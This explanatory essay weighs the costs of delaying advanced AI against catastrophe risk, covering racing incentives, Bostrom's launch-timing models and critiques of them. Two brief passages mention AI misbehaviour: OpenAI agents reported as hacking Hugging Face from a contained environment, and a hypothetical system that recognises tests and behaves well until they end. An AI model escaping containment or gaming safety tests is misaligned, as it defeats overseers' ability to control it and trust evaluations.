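# The Cost of Delaying Advanced AI and the Pressures on Developers to Move Quickly

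## Background: two arguments for speed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. A few companies are trying to build both, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about how quickly to do so. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

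The first of two arguments for moving quickly is that people miss out on the benefits of advanced AI while they wait for it. These lost benefits are the opportunity cost of delay. If advanced AI would bring better medicine, for example, people it could have saved will die before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He estimates that disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. To illustrate the scale, if AI-assisted medicine prevented one in ten of these deaths, a month's delay would mean about 510,000 more deaths (17,000 a day for 30 days).

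The other argument starts from rivalry: a company or state that slows down loses ground to competitors that do not, and the technology arrives at much the same time anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, put both arguments into half a sentence. Not building AI, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". (The other half of the sentence is that building it too fast is reckless.)

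The opportunity-cost argument is a claim about what is good, while the rivalry argument is mainly a prediction that developers and states will move quickly whether or not doing so is good. The second argument doesn't support the first, though people often think it does.

### Why neither argument implies the other

Even a single world government with no competitors could accept everything Bostrom says about the cost of waiting, and it would then have a reason to hurry. Bostrom treats the arrival date as if somebody could choose it, but he warns that nobody has full control over AGI timelines and that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

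The independence in the other direction takes a small example. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion to whichever gets there first, and the sum is the same whatever the date. At a normal pace each has an even chance. Hurrying costs a firm $10 billion and raises its chance to three in four if the other does not hurry. If both hurry, the odds are even again. One firm's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, is then:

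| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps normal pace | 50 | 25 |
| Firm hurries | 65 | 40 |

Each competitor gets $15 billion more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry, and each ends up with $40 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have had if neither had hurried. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no competitor gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

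If only one firm hurries, its expected winnings rise by $25 billion, all of it at the rival's expense, and hurrying costs it $10 billion. The firm therefore gains $15 billion, but the two firms together lose $10 billion.

Whether the world gains depends on how much earlier arrival is worth to everyone else, which the table leaves out. Suppose the product comes a year sooner when both firms hurry. The $20 billion spent on hurrying was mostly wasted if customers and patients value that year at $5 billion, but well worth it if they value it at $200 billion. The firms' payoffs are the same in both cases, so their haste is not evidence for either.

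Economists have studied such races for decades, mostly races for patents. These races can speed up progress, but the website IPdigIT (2014) points out that they also duplicate effort, since many contenders invest and only one wins. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation A Reformulation*, restate a result by the economist Loury that when the number of firms is fixed, each invests more in research and development than is best for society. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, conclude that firms in competitive markets also put too many resources into the most rewarding problems and tackle them too soon.

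Not all the evidence points towards excess, though. The economist Gilbert's review of research on competition and innovation cites studies in which the social return on research and development exceeds the private return. An innovator's profit includes what it took from rivals but excludes the value customers received beyond the price they paid. Private gain therefore overstates the social gain from speed if the first amount is larger, and understates it if the second is. Nobody has measured either amount for advanced AI, and a developer's eagerness to arrive first does not show which is larger.

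### Shared danger and the externality

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. One kind is a benefit that customers receive but don't pay for. Another is harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a present-day example. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of people without their consent, the victims bear costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product.

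The most important externality here is catastrophe. The catastrophe probability is the chance that developing or deploying advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The example can include such a danger by having each firm that hurries impose an expected loss of $10 billion on itself and another $10 billion on its rival. A firm deciding whether to hurry counts only its own $10 billion loss, and perhaps none of the harm to the public. A firm that hurries alone still gets $55 billion, compared with $50 billion at the normal pace, so both firms still hurry. Each then ends up with $20 billion, and their combined total falls from $100 billion to $40 billion.

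The result is not inevitable. If the loss to each exceeds $15 billion, neither firm hurries, because its own share of the damage outweighs what it would gain by hurrying. The claim about behaviour is therefore open to dispute, like the claim about value, and theorists do dispute it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a winner-takes-all race in which catastrophe falls equally on winner and loser. Because the loss is the same for both, it does not affect the choice between moving first and moving second, and rational firms deploy even when the expected result is negative. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances in the background. These firms can settle into pausing when their AI models are not too far ahead of what safety research can handle. Racing is not good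 in either analysis, and in Tan's, competitors always deploy sooner than a planner acting for both of them would.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates three motives for a developer to hurry: impatience for the payoff, the part of the danger that falls on other labs, and the chance to take the prize from them. In his baseline with three labs, the first two supply less than a tenth of the motive needed to explain racing at full speed. The contest for the prize supplies the rest, but only as a residual, because Gan sets its strength at whatever makes the labs race that fast. His inputs are also an illustrative scenario, not estimates. If labs really would go that fast in a world with those risks, his model attributes most of the reason to rivalry.

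The rivalry argument is a strong objection to unilateral restraint, in which one developer or state slows down while its rivals remain free to continue. In the original table, where both firms are hurrying, a firm that slows down by itself drops from 40 to 25, its rival rises to 65, and the product arrives nearly as soon as before. A common rule, meaning a limit on speed or risk that binds every competitor at once, gives each firm 50. The rivalry argument therefore has little force against a common rule, unless an important rival is outside it.

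### Hazard, discounting and whose lives count

A hazard is the rate, per month or year, at which a bad event occurs if it has not occurred yet. Gan uses the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year (1 − e^−0.12). This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. Death rates are also hazards. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07 percent a year, and Bostrom notes that anyone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007). He assumes that superintelligent medicine might achieve this.

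Few people value a year of life in the distant future as much as they value next year. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than a present one. At 3 percent, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 23 percent of its full value (1/1.03^50). Discounting favours speed for a company, because its reward comes when advanced AI arrives. For a person weighing a longer life against the danger of a botched launch, it often favours delay, because most of the gain lies centuries ahead and is heavily discounted, while the danger is near and counts almost in full. In Bostrom's calculations, a discount rate moves the best launch date later, unless life after AGI would be so much better that people are impatient for the quality as well as the length.

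Bostrom's calculations also depend on whose interests he counts. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts possible future people, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. The choice matters a great deal because extinction would cut short the lives of people in the first group and prevent those possible future people from living at all. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left the impersonal analysis for future work, and that anyone asking which timeline is best all things considered would have to consider other important factors.

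On either view, almost all of the hoped-for benefit requires aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend and stays under human control.

### Later development, later deployment

"Delay" can mean at least two things. A developer can build a system later, or build it and wait before deploying it. Bostrom models the total wait as the time until AGI is technically deployable plus any deliberate pause after that. A month's delay in either period is the same to a patient waiting for a cure, but the amount of safety progress differs. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their research, whereas before then they have to work on weaker precursors. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after the system is built and diminishing returns later, so in many of his scenarios the best course is to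 develop quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

The burst is an assumption, if a reasonable one. The scheme also works best if undeployed systems can do little harm, which events in 2026 gave reason to doubt. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were supposed to be doing assigned tasks inside a contained environment. Some of the danger arises during building and testing, which a pause before deployment doesn't address but a delay in training might. Anthropic's latest move was to delay training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first large stage of making its next model, until at least January.

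Either kind of delay may make AI safer or merely postpone it. If a one-year delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 7, that reduction can be weighed against a year of lost benefits. If the probability stays at 10 percent, the delay loses a year of benefits without reducing the risk. Delay can also increase the risk. Gan distinguishes the risk from training a stronger model, which arises with each increase in capability, from the risk of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month. If safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime, slower development leaves the first risk unchanged and adds months of exposure to the second. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. For example, chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

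The case for slowing down depends on what developers do with the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause had no good plan for using it, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He and others use the word "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. For the delay to be useful, developers need enough safety investment, which is the staff, computing power, money and time they spend on making models safe rather than more capable.

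### The situation in December 2026

Several frontier developers are close together. The Business Times (2026), in *‘Beyond our control’*, quotes Amodei as saying that the American ones are "rarely more than a few months apart", and he called his own company's six-week training delay very substantial for that reason. Developers' revenues have grown fast, and Anthropic listed its shares in November. After the summer's safety incidents, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month six companies signed a White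 House accord on safety controls and audits, which, Gan observes, sets no limit on speed. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The rivalry argument roughly predicts this gap between what executives endorse and what their companies do, though the gap would also appear if the executives did not mean what they said.

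### The positions and what divides them

Because the two arguments are independent, people combine them in different ways. Bostrom holds that speed is often good for people now alive, even at high catastrophe probabilities, but he wants room for a short pause near the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book he is answering, regard disaster as almost certain and want a global ban, at least for a very long time. Amodei accepts the benefits but still wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legal speed limits. His worry about acting alone is common in the industry. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow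 down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

David Sacks, formerly of the Trump administration, has promoted the objection that slowing down lets foreign adversaries catch up. Someone can hold this view and still think early AGI would be bad, as long as they think a rival's AGI would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects even this case for speed, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it may not serve the racer's own interest.

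Some of these disagreements are about values, chiefly whether people who do not yet exist should count in the decision. Most are about facts that nobody yet knows well. These include how large the benefits would be, and how many years would pass between building a capable system and having a cure in clinics. It is also uncertain how much an extra month reduces the probability of catastrophe, and whether it matters when that month comes. Other open questions are whether competition reduces safety investment or companies also compete to be safe, and whether any rule could bind all the competitors whose speed matters, including those in China.

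## The argument that delay costs the lives of people now living

When campaigners called for a moratorium in 2023, some people replied that the terminally ill did not have time to wait. The argument is that the world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that matched them could do the work of hundreds of millions of such researchers, so a cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 might come within a few years. Some people accept this argument, and hope AI will save their own grandparents, yet still want to slow down because an irreversible catastrophe seems too likely. They agree with their opponents that delay would lead to deaths, but disagree about how much risk is justified to prevent them. Bostrom tried to calculate that level of risk in a working paper he released in early 2026.

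### Surgery, not Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building AGI to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because people who decline superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades, whereas someone who declines to play roulette is safe. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

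Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient may live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying during surgery, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to have it depends on how much risk the patient will accept, how much they value later years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. Bostrom includes each of these factors in his models as a number.

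He hopes superintelligent medicine could regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and restore old people to youthful health. He also expects aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, so refusing it would leave people exposed to those dangers as well as to ageing.

### The go/no-go rule

In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a failure probability of x, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent.

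The general version allows for other death rates, and for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before AGI and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. When a hazard is constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

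x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom gives these thresholds:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The lower row is for a world in which medicine improves but ageing continues, so people gain only 20 years. The 97 percent figure therefore depends almost entirely on stopping ageing. Even so, a third is well above the 1-in-10 chance of annihilation that some people already consider wildly irresponsible.

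The rule compares averages, which are an odd basis for a decision near the threshold. At a risk of 96 percent, people who choose to launch would probably die that day. The only reason to launch is a 4 percent chance of 1,400 years of life, which averages out to 56 years.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

In the next model, safety research cuts the catastrophe probability by a fixed fraction g each year. If the risk today is p₀, the risk of a launch at time t is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Expected remaining life is then

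E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives Bostrom's formula for the best date:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Rearranged, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and launch at once if the risk is already lower.

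Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, which puts this target at about 19 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, a year of research removes about 5 percentage points. Ordinary causes kill about 2.5 percent of people in that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. At 19 percent, a year of research removes only about 2 points. Ordinary causes still kill 2.5 percent of people, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

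In the table below, the target risks follow from the formula and the waits are Bostrom's own figures.

| Yearly cut in risk | Target risk | Wait if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
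| 90% | 1% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is most justified when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If research is fast, the system is safe within a couple of years, and if it is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

The model implies that someone who thinks safety research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year should want to launch immediately, even with a 50 percent chance of extinction. Pessimism about safety research is therefore a reason to launch sooner. Any launch date derived from the model depends on an assumed rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured.

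### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Discounting future years usually moves the launch later. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, while 40 years shrink only to 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice what people already have, rather than 35 times as much, and the go/no-go threshold falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In Bostrom's timing table, discounting changes the best choice for a person facing a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 1 percent a year from launching at once to waiting 29.1 years. With no safety progress, that person should never launch.

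If life after AGI is twice as good, the threshold at the same discount rate rises back to 72 percent and the 29-year wait disappears. But with safety progress of 10 percent a year, the target risk cannot rise above 34 percent, however good the future is. At a risk of 50 percent, even an infinitely good future is worth waiting about three and a half years for, because research during that time improves the odds of reaching it faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

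A higher discount rate can also lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on how much better life will be afterwards. At a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better afterwards, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life is twice as good.

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He represents this reluctance with a standard function from economics, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, life is twice as good after launch, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Accounting for this reluctance then lengthens the best wait from 6.7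 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is 20.6 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is 4.4 years and the risk at launch is 47.9 percent.

A γ of 0.26 implies mild caution. At that value, a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much (2^0.74), so a person would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet with a 39 percent chance of death. Many people who would refuse the coin flip would surely refuse that bet too. Researchers also estimated γ from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value a ninth century of life.

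### Quick to AGI, then a short pause

In the models so far, AGI could launch today. Bostrom then adds the wait before AGI exists and assigns rates to the burst of safety progress he expects afterwards. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. The risk therefore falls by about 30 percent in the first 3.6 months and by almost half in the first 1.3 years. Over the next five years, at the 5 percent rate, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter.

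These are the best pauses when safety progress is 5 percent a year before AGI exists. They include the 3 percent discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the mild risk aversion:

| AGI becomes available | Risk of launching today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
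| In 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few answers recur because the assumed rate of progress drops at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. These exact lengths mostly result from Bostrom's assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is more robust. The same number of people die during a month of waiting whenever it comes, so people should wait when research achieves the most.

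The same reasoning leads Bostrom to favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launch, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction, and a decision-maker could somehow have it at once. The best plan in the model is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch. At the assumed rates, the risk would by then be about 26 percent. Waiting the five years and then pausing for 1.3 years would reduce it to about 20 percent, but nearly 12 percent of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes during the five-year wait. The faster plan accepts 6 more percentage points of extinction risk to avoid those deaths.

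He also argues for a short pause because systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make bioweapons. With AGI available now and a 20 percent risk, a doubling of the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

### Letting test results decide

Once the system exists, developers can test it before they launch. To model this, Bostrom supposes that nobody initially knows how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that it fails the test equals its current risk. After each result, they revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

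A single test can change the estimated risk substantially. Before the first test, safety work lowers the average risk across the seven cases from 50 percent to 40. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and failing it raises the estimate to about 64.

Developers therefore need a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. In the scenario with AGI available now and later progress of 5 percent a year, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9 percent to 20.6 percent. With later progress of 10 percent a year, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent. Tests raise expected utility by about 3 percent in both cases.

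The tests Bostrom imagines are too weak to reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but, conveniently, more dangerous systems fail them more often. That would not hold for a system that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over, and developers would be falsely reassured when it passed. Bostrom also warns that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

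### Why the old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner

No single launch date suits everyone, because people differ in how long they have left to live. The following figures come from putting other life expectancies into Bostrom's basic timing formula, assuming an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year as safety improves. Someone with 40 years left should want to wait 9.4 years, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12.7. Someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, and would do so at any initial risk up to about 65 percent.

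Poverty and misery have a similar effect. A person whose life is hard has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom considers the reply that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait longer. He finds that their youth narrows the gap between poor and rich countries in remaining years of life but does not close it.

Many people think policy should give extra weight to whoever is worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. The worst off generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving them extra weight would justify an even shorter wait.

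The "full cup" view, as Bostrom calls it, would justify a considerably longer delay. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. The benefit of a successful launch would then be much smaller, and people who have not yet had their 70 years would have the most to lose from a failed one. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If they value their remaining time so highly while ill, a limit of 70 healthy years is hard to defend. But wanting another year at 80 does not establish that someone would want another thousand.

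### Killing 97 percent to save 3

One objection to the paper starts from a footnote, where Bostrom says the catastrophe probability could stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The go/no-go rule would then treat a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. It would approve of killing 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the gamble, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone.

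He answers that the rule determines only when launching raises life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it omits. He also thinks that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected outcomes are the same. And the killing would produce extreme inequality between the victims and the survivors, which many people object to in itself.

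Most people distinguish between killing and allowing a risk, so this is a fair reply to the comparison. It is less convincing as an account of the numbers' purpose. The later models give lower risk thresholds, but a 20 percent chance of extinction still counts the same in them as the certain death of one person in five. He denies that the rule identifies an acceptable risk, but the titles of his threshold tables include the phrase "Acceptable AI-risk".

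### Children, parents and the survival of humanity

Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might prefer a later and safer launch for the sake of her grandchildren. But younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, who cannot wait as long, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

This covers only affection between people who are already alive. Many of them also want humanity to continue after their deaths, and no opposite wish cancels that one. Bostrom leaves this wish out of his calculations, but because existing people hold it, there is some case for counting it even in a person-affecting analysis.

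Including it could change the answer a lot. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety progress lowers it by 10 percent a year, the best launch in the basic timing model comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent, and gives about 910 expected years of life. If people would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent. This modest sacrifice reduces the risk so much because, near the best date, expected lifespan changes slowly while the risk is still falling quickly.

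However, the sacrifice falls on particular people. About 39 percent of people now alive would die before the later launch, compared with 21 percent before the earlier one.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found a similar gap between selfish and wider concerns. In this earlier timing model, risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks, which Binder found worrying.

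### Medicine without superintelligence

Most of Bostrom's tables hold the ordinary death rate constant until launch, which assumes that medicine will not improve. He admits that this assumption matters. If people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he writes, launching in 50 years might make sense. Waiting that long would then involve less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

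He also tries an extreme case in which the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists. With AGI available now and a risk of 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it lengthens to 14.9 years.

Critics complain that he calculates what such a breakthrough would do without estimating how likely it is. He does give reasons to doubt that it will come soon. New treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the world's population, and research on ageing has so far progressed slowly. But he agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits acceptable, and that AI short of AGI might help bring it about.

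A smaller improvement in ordinary medicine would hardly affect whether to build superintelligence, but it would be a strong reason to build it later. If remaining life expectancy doubled to 80 years, the go/no-go threshold would fall only from 97 percent to 94. In the timing model, with a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent annual progress, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the target risk would fall from 19 percent to 10.

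### Who agreed to the operation?

The angriest published criticism of Bostrom's paper is *Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, and was shocked that a leading thinker on extinction risk would mostly favour moving quickly.

Häggström objects to counting only people alive today, especially since Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who might live in the far future. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from certain assumptions, which Bostrom need not share. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which analysis he publishes now and which he leaves for a future that may never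 come.

Bostrom has answered this charge from other critics. He says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be one part of a more complex view, so its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. The paper's title does limit its scope to "existing people", and Bostrom opens the forum version by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. But the surgery analogy does not include these caveats, and it is much easier to remember than they are.

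The models' assumptions are also more favorable to superintelligence than they may appear. The models assume that a launch ends either in extinction or in a long, good life for everyone. But a small group could use AI to keep everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than death, or could keep the new medicine for itself. Accounting for either possibility would lower the risk worth taking. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would share in the benefits outside the paper's scope. He does mention that the models also omit the possibility that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the risk worth taking.

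Häggström's other main complaint is about consent, which is not covered in the paper. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. In his view, overriding their wishes to increase their expected lifespan would be a kind of paternalism. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

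This objection concerns consent, where the surgery analogy is weakest. A surgeon asks the patient, and one patient's refusal does not stop anyone else from having the operation. People cannot choose individually whether to have superintelligence, because it would affect everyone, including those who would rather live out an ordinary life. A defender of speed can reply that delay is also a choice some people impose on others, and that the dying have not consented to it either. That is true, but it supports asking the dying for their consent as well.

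## The argument that lower extinction risk outweighs delay

The analogy to bypass surgery leaves out people who have not been born yet. There could be so many of them that a small reduction in the chance of extinction would matter more than all the deaths a delay would cause. Bostrom wrote the best-known version of this argument 23 years before he made the surgery analogy.

### Astronomical waste

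Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by noting that most of the energy of the stars currently benefits nobody. An advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and use that energy to support people with worthwhile lives. The longer this is delayed, the more of those potential lives are lost.

He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If the average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. If each lifetime lasts a century, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. A delay of less than a thousandth of a second would lose as many potential lives as there are people alive now, about 8 billion.

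Bostrom reaches a much larger estimate by assuming that people live as computer simulations. He supposes that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds. The loss is then about 10²⁹ lives for each second of delay. This estimate holds only if simulated minds are conscious, which is why he also gives an estimate for biological humans.

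Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, because extinction would lose the whole future while a delay loses only the first part of it. If a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years of delay. Bostrom's own figure is more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a billion.

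The population estimates cancel out of this calculation because the number of lives per year multiplies both the gain and the loss. Only the length of the future relative to the delay matters. Bostrom therefore argues that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should minimise existential risk, which he defines as the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

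He says the conclusion still holds if future lives are discounted somewhat, but the discount has to be small. At 3 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about 33 years of present benefits, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they think a life matters equally whenever it is lived.

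The argument also depends on humanity being fairly safe once it has survived the present danger. In a paper that Riley Harris's *Summary* condenses, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. Oddly, the case for reducing them is stronger when they are lower. For example, if humanity faced a 20 percent chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to complete about four more centuries, and cutting the risk to 19 percent in this century alone would add only five years. If the risk were 1 percent in every century, removing it for this century would add a hundred years. Aligned superintelligence might be an exception, because it could reduce the later risks too. Anyone who uses the 10-million-year figure in the debate about AI is assuming some lasting reduction of this kind.

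### A rule for when to launch

Humanity would also have to survive the delay. If the background risk of extinction, from causes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, were just 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. A delay of millions of years therefore illustrates how much survival is worth, but it is not a workable plan.

A practical rule has to weigh the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive and end up with aligned superintelligence, and a failed launch means extinction. Let d be the yearly background hazard, and let the launch risk p start at p₀ and fall at a proportional rate of s a year. The chance of success from a launch at time t is

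e^(−dt) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)).

Waiting a little longer improves the odds of a good launch at a rate of s × p. It also risks losing a launch that would have gone well, at a rate of d × (1 − p). The best moment comes when these are equal, which gives

p = d/(s + d).

Binder's 2021 model has the same structure. In its general form, the best launch date is when the chance of alignment is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard rate. Binder assumes that the launch risk falls exponentially, which gives the formula above.

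None of the inputs in this example is measured. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent today and s is 10 percent a year. With Binder's background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years. People who care only about their own survival should use their own death hazard instead. At Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year, they should launch when the risk has fallen to 20 percent, after about 9 years, which is similar to the result in his basic timing model.

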